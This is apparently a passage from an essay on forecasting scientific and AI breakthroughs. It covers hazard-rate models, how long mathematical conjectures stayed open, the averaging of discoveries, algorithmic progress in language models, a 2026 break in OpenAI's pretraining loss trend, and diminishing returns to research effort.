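Before starting, each student had also ranked five problems of each type by how likely she thought she was to solve them. These rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with success on algebra problems and only 0.08 on insight problems, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The measure compares pairs of problems in which a student solved one and failed the other. A correlation of 0.40 means that she had ranked the two in the right order about 70% of the time, and 0.08 means 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

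The students were overconfident too. On average, they expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%. They expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems and solved 55%. Metcalfe and Wiebe consider the evidence for greater overconfidence on insight problems fairly weak.

However, success on the insight problems was quite predictable from how many students had solved each one. When Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the problems this way, the ranking predicted a student's success much better than the student's own ranking did, with a correlation of 0.77 for insight problems and 0.60 for algebra. This suggests that a forecaster should give more weight to a track record than to the confidence of the person doing the work. But nobody has yet solved an open research problem, so the track record has to come from other problems, which may be harder or easier.

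A feeling of progress can be a sign that the answer is wrong. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, people who solved a problem correctly had usually reported almost no increase beforehand in how close they felt to the answer. Those who gave a wrong answer had reported a more gradual increase, perhaps because they were convincing themselves that their answer was right.

Later work has raised doubts about the contrast in the ratings. The 1987 experiments compared different sets of problems, which might differ in difficulty or familiarity as well as the need for insight. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) avoided this by using a single set of problems. The researchers showed 51 students videos of magic tricks, asked them to work out how each trick was done, and asked whether the solution had come in an "Aha!"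 moment. The students said yes in 29% of the 971 trials the researchers kept.

Hedne and colleagues, who included Metcalfe, found no difference in how the ratings developed. On a 100-point scale, closeness rose by an average of 3 points before an "Aha!" solution and by less than 1 point before the others. The same mental process may lead to both kinds of solution, or the measurements may have been too coarse to show a difference. Hedne and colleagues had to drop 70% of the trials from this comparison, and the rest had only three or four ratings each, while the 1987 study allowed up to 40. Either way, the result doesn't help forecasters. The ratings stayed nearly flat before both kinds of solution, so the students didn't feel the ordinary ones coming either.

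Other psychologists deny that insight problems are a distinct class. People often solve supposed insight problems step by step, and Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, conclude that "insight problems *per se* do not exist". They gave 80 students twenty such puzzles and checked whether students were more likely to report an "Aha!" moment when their ratings of how close they felt to the solution had stayed flat. Case by case, the correlation was only 0.08. Yet students reported an "Aha!" for 76% of the solutions that came without a rise in these ratings and for 51% of those that came after one, which looks like a stronger link than the correlation suggests. Laukkonen and Tangen point out that someone can feel steady progress along the wrong path and then suddenly see the right one.

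These doubts matter because Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight as a solution that comes without a gradual rise in the ratings. That definition makes it trivially true that nobody feels an insight coming. The failure of the students' advance rankings is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the definition or the ratings.

It is unclear how far any of this carries over to research. The puzzles took minutes, and the students knew that each had an answer. Researchers often don't know whether their problem has one. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's fifth postulate from his other assumptions, which is impossible. But researchers get partial results along the way, unlike someone stuck on the water lilies puzzle.

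### Waiting times when the odds are known

Suppose a forecaster ignores everybody's feelings and somehow knows the true hazard rate, h, and that it is constant. The probability that the idea has still not arrived after t years is then

P = e^(−ht)

With a hazard rate of 5% a year, P falls to one half after 14 years, which is the median wait. The 80% interval runs from 2 to 46 years, with a 10% chance that the idea arrives sooner and a 10% chance that it takes longer. The average wait is 1/h, or 20 years, which is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up.

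| Hazard rate per year | Median wait | 80% interval | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 years | 6 months to 12 years | 5 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 2 to 46 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 69 years | 11 to 230 years | 100 years |

A higher hazard rate brings both ends of the interval closer, but the top is always about 22 times the bottom. The range is proportionally much narrower for a manufactured product whose cost falls 10% a year with a volatility of 10%. A forecaster who knows both figures would have an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 10 years for when the cost first reaches half its present level. Her interval is narrower because the cost gets there through many small changes, while a new idea arrives all at once.

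As with Anna, the earlier forecaster who knew the hazard rate exactly, years without success don't change the expected wait. If the rate is a constant 5% a year, the expected wait after ten years without success is still 20 years, so the expected date is ten years later than it was at the start. A forecaster who says decade after decade that the idea is twenty years away would therefore be right every time until it arrived.

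In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, so forecasters, like Ben after his two fruitless years, have to lower their forecasts as time passes without the idea arriving. The expected remaining wait therefore gets longer.

### How long mathematical conjectures stayed open

Mathematics provides some of the best data on real waiting times, because the starting date and the solution are both usually clear. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written by Bergal for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, covers conjectures that the group found on Wikipedia in 2014, with their status updated in 2020. The analysis includes unsolved conjectures, because leaving them out would make waits look too short. If a conjecture has been open for 80 years, for example, the wait is at least 80 years.

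The share of conjectures still open very closely followed the constant-hazard formula, with a half-life of 117 years, or a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. If that rate applied to a newly posed conjecture, there would be an 80% chance of its being solved between 18 and 390 years from now.

The list is far from a random sample, and it has biases in opposite directions. Harder conjectures are more likely to become famous, and a question settled within a month may never get a name, so the half-life of ordinary open questions is probably much shorter than the list's. But people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was eventually solved, which would make the waits look too short. Bergal mentions both problems, and also that there are few data points from the most recent hundred years.

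Even if the data were perfect, the smooth curve would not show that each conjecture had a constant hazard rate, because conjectures differ in difficulty and mathematicians settle the easy ones first. Suppose half of them start with a rate of 5% a year and half with 0.2%. The average rate is 2.6% at first, but after fifty years nearly all the easy ones have been settled, and the average for the rest has dropped to 0.6%. The AI Impacts data do not show such a decline. This may be because the number of mathematicians grew enormously over the same centuries, which would have raised the rate for the hard conjectures that remained. If so, the overall rate stayed constant because two trends happened to cancel out, and they might not continue to.

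AI Impacts collected the data because open theoretical problems in AI may resemble open problems in mathematics. The comparison is loose for AI research as a whole, because much of the work is experimental and a method can improve a model long before anyone can explain why it works.

### When the hazard rate changes

New tools can change the rate abruptly. If a problem has a hazard rate of 1% a year and a new instrument raises it to 20%, the median remaining wait falls from 69 years to three and a half. A forecaster who had estimated the old rate perfectly would still greatly overestimate the wait. Mathematics may be going through such a change. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open since 1946.

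More people can also raise the rate. If ten researchers each have a 0.5% chance per year and follow separate approaches, their combined rate is about 5%. If they all try the same approach, the total is lower, because they tend to fail together.

Quanta Magazine (2026) describes newcomers to a website about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of its most active commenters, Wouter van Doorn, works for a customer-service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. In 2024 he took six months off to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable AI models were becoming, although he did not particularly want to use them at the time. AI progress therefore helped draw him into the search before AI had contributed any mathematics. An estimate of the chance of a solution based on the number of professional mathematicians would not have included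 him.

A breakthrough can be easier to predict when it depends on a series of partial results. Suppose a problem needs four ideas, and each has a hazard rate of 20% a year once the previous one is in place. The average total wait is 20 years, the same as for a single idea with a hazard rate of 5% a year. But the 80% interval is 9 to 33 years, compared with 2 to 46 for the single idea, because a quick step can make up for a slow one. The forecaster can also update as each idea arrives. Once three are in place, the expected remaining wait is 5 years.

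Tracking which ideas a problem still needs helps a forecaster only if she can tell how many it requires and which are already in place. That can be hard, as it was with Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated in about 1637 and which was still unproved in the 1980s. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of another conjecture, about objects called elliptic curves. That was a good reason to raise the hazard rate (the chance of a proof in a given year if none has yet been found), because elliptic curves were at the centre of modern research. But many experts thought the other conjecture was itself out of reach. Andrew Wiles began working on it that year and told almost nobody, so forecasters couldn't see his progress, which was the most useful evidence about when a proof would come. He announced a proof in 1993 and, with Richard Taylor, repaired a gap in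 it the following year.

### Discoverers who were wrong about their own field

Some well-known misjudgements came from the people closest to the discovery. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider trials, that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and, within weeks, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases neutrons that break up others. A team under Enrico Fermi produced the first one in Chicago in December 1942.

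Rutherford's reasoning was sound for the method he knew, because firing particles at atoms one by one took far more energy than it released. He could not take into account an idea that nobody had yet had, which is the situation Popper described. But he could have given a low probability to someone finding a better method, instead of dismissing the possibility.

These stories are a very biased sample, because the pessimistic forecasts that people still quote a century later are the ones that were soon followed by success. If we read Wilbur's remark as giving an even chance of flight within fifty years, and assume a constant hazard rate, the chance of flight within two years was nearly 3%. If a hundred inventors made equally pessimistic forecasts about a hundred different machines, and every forecast was perfectly calibrated, about three of them would still succeed within two years, so a few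 such stories don't show that experts are too pessimistic.

Forecasts that are too optimistic are easier to forget. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. In 1975 no experiment was close to producing more energy than it used. No single event proved Bhabha wrong, whereas forecasts like Wilbur's fail on a particular day, often in front of witnesses. Finding out which error is more common requires a full list of forecasts, collected before anyone knows how they turned out.

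## How irregular discoveries add up to steady trends, and when they do not

A forecaster who cannot predict when any single discovery will come may still predict a field's yearly progress well. If a year brings many discoveries, the ones that come late and the ones that come early roughly cancel out. How closely they cancel depends mostly on how many discoveries there are and how much they differ in size.

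### The square-root rule

Suppose that discoveries arrive at random, independently of each other, and that an average year brings n of them. The number in any one year then has a variance of n, so its standard deviation is √n. If all the discoveries are the same size, the year's total gain has a relative spread of

√n / n = 1/√n

That is 10% for a hundred small discoveries a year and 50% for four large ones.

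Suppose two AI companies are improving their training methods. In an average year, the first finds 100 improvements, each a compute multiplier of 1.01, and the second finds four, each a multiplier of 1.28. Multipliers compound, so in a typical year both companies reach a total multiplier of about 2.7. But within one standard deviation of the average, the first company finds 90 to 110 improvements, for a total of 2.4 to 3.0, while the second finds two to six, for a total of 1.6 to 4.4. In Farmer and Lafond's terms for manufacturing costs, the companies have the same drift, but the second has five times the volatility.

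Longer periods are easier to predict in relative terms. Over ten years the first company expects 1,000 improvements, with a spread of 3%, and the second expects 40, with a spread of 16%.

The rule fails when discoveries share a cause. If changes in chip supply and budgets move everyone's output up or down by 20% in a typical year, the first company's spread rises from 10% to 22%, and no number of extra discoveries would bring it below 20%. Copies of a single AI model working as researchers could share many such causes.

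### When a few discoveries carry most of the gain

Real discoveries vary greatly in size, so averaging smooths out less of the variation in their total. Suppose an average year brings 100 discoveries of size 1 and one of size 100, for an expected total of 200. The small discoveries add 100 to the variance and the large one adds 100², or 10,000, so the standard deviation is about 100, half the expected total.

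| Discoveries in an average year | Spread of one year's total | Spread of ten years' total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of equal size | 10% | 3% |
| 4 of equal size | 50% | 16% |
| 100 small, and 1 worth as much as all of them | 50% | 16% |

So these 101 discoveries are no more predictable than four equal ones. In general, this effective number is the square of the sum of the sizes divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 200²/10,100, or about 4.

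Discovery sizes are heavy-tailed when very large discoveries are rare but make up much of the total. A common example is a power law, in which the chance that a discovery is larger than x falls as x^(−k). If k is above 2, the square-root rule still holds for large numbers of discoveries. If k is between 1 and 2, averaging reduces the spread more slowly. At k = 1.5, halving the spread takes eight times as many discoveries rather than four times as many. If k is 1 or below, averaging does not work, because the largest discovery tends to make up a big part of the total however many discoveries there are.

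Heavy tails also make past records misleading. If a very large discovery comes once in twenty years on average, 61% of ten-year records will not contain one. A forecaster who extends such a record will expect too little progress and give too narrow a range. If the record does include a very large discovery, she will expect too much.

### A steady estimate for language models

Language models are a good place to look for these effects because researchers have measured the same quantity, called loss or log-perplexity, for more than a decade. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right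 token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They wanted to separate better methods from sheer size, so they started with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/S^a + B/D^b

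Here L is the loss, S is the model size, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The constants A, B, a and b are fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues then let each unit of size and data count for more each year, as it would if methods were improving, and found the yearly rate of increase that fitted best.

They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means compute efficiency improved by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

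Ho and colleagues assumed a constant exponential rate of progress and estimated its size, so their result is not evidence that progress was steady. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, including some in which better methods changed the exponents a and b. Those versions typically explained 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out data, compared with about 91% for the version they chose. The data were too noisy to distinguish a smooth improvement from a few changes that altered how models scale.

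The history of other kinds of software gives us reason not to assume smooth progress. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms, in which many stagnated while others improved massively.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the methods directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with ablation experiments, removing or replacing one component of a model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components, such as newer ways of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the components reduced it by less than a factor of 10, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

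The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that a model with all the changes would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older type of model, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. A company that multiplies its researchers' separate gains could therefore greatly overestimate its progress.

To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute that developers used in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, gives a gap of about 77 times.

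The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured bigger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The two rules give similar results at the small scales where Kaplan's team had tested theirs, but following Kaplan's rule wastes more compute as the compute budget grows.

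Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute. Because multipliers compound, their shares have to be worked out on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6x | 12% |

Gains this uneven are equivalent to 1.8 discoveries of equal size, according to the formula for the effective number. On that basis, measured progress should have been extremely irregular.

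Progress could still have been steady, because the benefit of the two big changes grew with scale, and compute grew steadily. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run might save a factor of 4 in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the larger run would come about eight years after the smaller one, and the saving from this single discovery would grow by a steady 17% a year in between, even if nobody discovered anything new.

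A forecaster who extends the efficiency trend may thus be relying mainly on continued growth in compute. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency could improve more slowly even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate. Davidson thinks the effect is modest for companies that compare each model with the previous year's. In another invented example, the new methods look about 3 times as efficient at the new model's scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old model's scale.

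The measured improvement also depends heavily on the starting point. By 2023, methods had improved 3,360-fold over the LSTM but less than 10-fold over the early Transformer.

The 352-fold figure is the weakest part of this analysis, because it extends a trend from tiny models to ones thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in training data (up to 3 times) and in how models divide text into tokens (about 1.7 times), because estimates of both were highly uncertain. Including them at full value would raise the share of "all other changes" from 12% to 26%, but two changes would still account for most of the total.

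### Many small steps or a few decisive ideas

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI progress would come in small steps or in leaps. Hanson argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements spread over many organisations, so no single project was likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence might depend on a few deep insights. He pointed out that fairly little evolution separates human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans went to the Moon. He thought a project that found the last missing insight might go from unimpressive to overwhelming very quickly.

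The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a position close to Hanson's in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds". He argued mainly that before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous impact, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has a large impact. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano accepted that big jumps happen, but thought they were most common in small, neglected fields. The square-root rule supports this, since a field with more researchers usually makes more discoveries a year. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that people can nearly always find a smooth curve after the event, but that they could not have used it beforehand to predict what was about to become possible.

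Gundlach and colleagues' work supports Yudkowsky's view of where the gains come from, at least for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Still, the Transformer built on earlier work. Its central mechanism, attention, had been in use since 2014 as an addition to older designs, and the 2017 team built a whole model around it.

Measures of what AI systems can do show changes of slope instead of leaps, which looks more like what Hanson and Christiano expected. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. When Epoch AI tested different curves on four measures of capability, three showed an acceleration at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. The exception was based on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

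One idea at one company can double the slope of an index that tracks the best model rather than the average one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of forum comments, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2026) separates the trend by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such acceleration until late 2025. Anthropic's models then overtook OpenAI's. If both accelerations came from training models to reason, as nostalgebraist suspects, that idea roughly doubled each company's pace but did not give OpenAI a lasting lead.

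One direct bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano went slightly in Yudkowsky's favour. In 2021 he gave more than a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%, to an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If Yudkowsky's probability is taken as twice Christiano's, this result should move someone who was undecided between their views from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's, which is a small change for a dispute this broad.

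On the whole, the evidence suggests that a few ideas supplied most of the efficiency gains, while growing compute, growing research effort and competition between companies spread the effects of those ideas over years. Yudkowsky's most important claim was about AI systems that can improve themselves without human help, and data from 2012 to 2025 provide little evidence for or against it.

### A break in OpenAI's pretraining record

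A much sharper change of slope appears in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. The loss is for each model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

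*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR. The record covers 13 models tested on the same text from OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. The paper fits two straight lines that meet at a date chosen to suit the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that models gave the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year at first, and then by about 17% a year. At the new pace, OpenAI needed about half a year to match the progress of the previous three or four years.

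The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration itself. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is also very sensitive to the slower slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the loss had been falling by 0.05 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be a threefold acceleration.

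Anthropic's figures support this caution. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes the company's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so the two curves are not directly comparable.

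Part of the break could also be measurement error, a possibility that Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's set of test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The token change came in 2024, so it could distort the flat part of the curve but would not easily explain a steep fall two years later.

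Even if the break is real, overall AI progress may not have changed pace. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changed slope at the same time. Capability had also risen before without a matching drop in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and that improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

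This would be a simple case of averaging. OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning while pretraining barely improved, and then pretraining improved quickly. An index that reflects both can rise more steadily than either one. But with only two sources of progress the averaging is weak, so a period in which both sped up or both stalled would be clearly visible in the index.

### Whether anyone could have dated the break

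The earlier loss curve showed no sign of a break in February 2026. The loss had fallen slowly for more than three years, and a forecaster who extended the line would have predicted a further drop of about 0.02 over the coming year. Using the scaling law, she would have predicted an even smaller drop, because each doubling of size and data reduces the loss by less than the one before.

She could have allowed for a break without knowing its date. If she had guessed that sharp changes of slope happen at random, once every four years on average, her 80% interval for the time until the next one would have run from 5 months to 9 years. METR made a similar allowance in November 2025, three months before the break, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead but said it could not rule out a significant departure, for example because of an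 algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. The warning was sensible, but METR did not attach a date or probability to it.

It takes time to recognise a break in a trend, even after it has happened. Two lines that meet at a freely chosen point always fit past data at least as well as one line, so a forecaster needs later data to tell a real change from noise. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first suggested that time horizons had started growing faster in 2024 based on six data points, and could confirm it only after more models had come out. Epoch AI used data up to November 2025 to date the acceleration to April 2024.

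People inside OpenAI had better evidence than any trend curve. The pseudonymous forum commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and then quickly trained larger models with compute it already had. As support, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

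If gw is right, researchers may have been making small improvements at a steady rate all along, but the improvements did not reach a finished model until somebody removed the one obstacle blocking them all. The break would then have required no single great idea or sudden speed-up in research. The square-root rule would not apply, because it assumes that improvements arrive independently, and these would have arrived together. OpenAI's record is not enough to test this explanation. It gives dates but not the training compute of each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

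An employee who saw the repaired training process work in small experiments could probably have predicted the date of the break in the trend to within a few months. But during the two years of failures, the same employee might have expected each new attempt to succeed. Outsiders could not extend the curve, because OpenAI did not publish it until nine months after the slope changed. Even with the curve, they could have predicted little about its practical consequences. Yudkowsky, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

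## Diminishing returns to research effort

A trend can be steady because many discoveries average out, but also because people put more work into the research every year. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a field needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace. Growth economists have tried to measure how many more it needs.

### The idea production function

Their main tool is the idea production function, an equation for how much new knowledge a field gains in a year, given its research labour and the knowledge it already has. The usual version comes from the economist Charles Jones (1995):

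(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

A is the field's output, such as the efficiency of a piece of software, and the left side is the growth rate of A. E is the research effort that year, for example the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as output rises. At β = 1, a field that has doubled its output needs twice the effort for the next 1% gain. The exponent λ sets how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

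Take λ = 1 for now. Collecting the A terms on one side and adding up over time gives

A^β = βθI + constant

where I is cumulative research effort, meaning all the researcher-years so far. Once output is far above its starting level the constant hardly matters, and with suitable units the equation becomes

A = I^r, with r = 1/β

The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If λ is not 1, the same formula holds with r = λ/β, provided effort grows exponentially.

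This is a learning curve with research effort in place of units produced. Under Wright's law, a typical product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, so a dollar buys 1.25 times as much, which corresponds to r = 0.32.

| r | Cumulative effort needed to double output | Effort needed for ten times the output | Wait for the next doubling, if a team of constant size has worked for 10 years |
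|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x | 100x | 30 years |
| 1 | 2x | 10x | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.4x | 3.2x | 4 years |

With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth slows at any value of r. Even at r = 2, the second doubling from now takes 6 years and the third takes 8. Output can keep growing by a fixed percentage a year only if effort also grows exponentially. At r = 0.5, effort has to grow about 20% a year for output to grow 10% a year.

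### The researchers behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is now more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. Over about 45 years, that number grew roughly 7% a year, or doubled about every 11 years.

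A rough calculation shows how much the trend depended on this growth. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. If the industry had stopped adding researchers in the early 1970s, after years of expanding its research effort at the same 7% a year, the formula implies that density would have doubled about 11 times since then instead of 22, and that the latest doubling would have taken about seven years.

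So anyone who extended Moore's law in 1975 was also predicting that chip companies would keep hiring more researchers. If budgets had stopped growing, the forecast could have failed even if researchers were as inventive as expected.

Inputs to AI research have grown much faster. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. The efficiency of training language models improved about 3-fold a year over the same period. At that rate of hiring, OpenAI would have 70 times as many staff after five years. A forecaster who extends the efficiency trend for five years has to assume that staff will grow that much, that AI systems will do the work instead, or that progress can continue with less research effort.

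### Criticisms of the measurements

Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues treat equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the paper, questions that benchmark. If 22 doublings made chips about 4 million times as dense, and the workforce grew 18-fold, each researcher now adds over 200,000 times as many transistors per chip as in the 1970s. Measured by transistors added, ideas have become far easier to find. The objection matters less for forecasting, because the industry needed the extra researchers to keep doubling density, however ideas are counted.

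Effort is also hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues measured it for the whole US economy by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that a graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015, and that the extra people a field hires may be less productive than those it already had.

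It is often unclear which research to include in a measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because the decline depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a data series that covered all of it. Erdil and colleagues also cite a critique by Guzey and others, who argue that the result for Moore's law changes a lot under other reasonable measures of effort.

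The usual measure of research output for a whole economy is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. Mistakes in any of these figures end up in the remainder. Erdil and colleagues compare estimates for China after 1978, in which productivity grows 3.6% a year in one set and hardly at all in another.

The most serious criticism is that the US data contain little information for estimating λ and β separately. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for this purpose. When they tested whether the number of researchers affected productivity, they could not rule out that it had no effect (p = 0.13).

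Cost curves have the same problem, since production and time rise together and either could explain the fall in cost. It would be very strange if research did nothing for productivity, which suggests that these data cannot measure its effect without further assumptions. If we assume that more research helps, the US data give a fairly precise r of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found by a different method. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the US. But the follow-up used the same method as Bloom and colleagues, so it does little to answer these criticisms.

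### Why ten researchers are worth less than ten times one

Suppose ten researchers each choose one of ten equally promising ideas to test, without consulting each other. Some will choose the same idea, so on average they will test only 6.5 different ones. Twenty researchers would test 8.8, so doubling the team increases the number of ideas tested by only about a third.

Better coordination would prevent this duplication, but the eleventh researcher would then have to work on an idea that was not among the ten most promising. Some researchers also have to wait for other people's results. Economists call the combined effect "stepping on toes" and measure it with λ. In a year, N researchers achieve as much as N^λ researchers would if they never got in each other's way.

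In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that λ is 0.6 for AI research, which means ten researchers get about four times as much done as one. Erdil and colleagues estimate that λ is 0.39 for a chess program, which lowers the multiple to about 2.5.

Faster researchers avoid most of this loss, because someone who thinks quickly knows the result of her first idea before she chooses the second. Davidson and Houlden compare a company that gets 30 times as many researchers with one whose researchers think 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, the larger team provides 7.7 times as much useful labour as before, and the faster team 30 times as much. Davidson and Houlden also assume that progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, so with compute fixed, the pace of progress rises with the square root of useful labour. The larger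 team makes progress 2.8 times as fast as before, and the faster team 5.5 times.

AI systems could be more numerous and faster than human researchers. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they tend to produce the same ideas, but they could also share results more quickly.

A forecaster who knows only r can't predict how much a sudden increase in researchers would speed up progress. Two fields can both have r = 1, one with λ and β equal to 1 and the other with λ and β equal to 0.4. If effort has always grown steadily, their records can look identical. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast in the first field and only 2.5 times as fast in the second. Automation could cause such an increase, and data from a period of steady growth would not show which kind of field AI research is.

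### Estimates for software and AI methods

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
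| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

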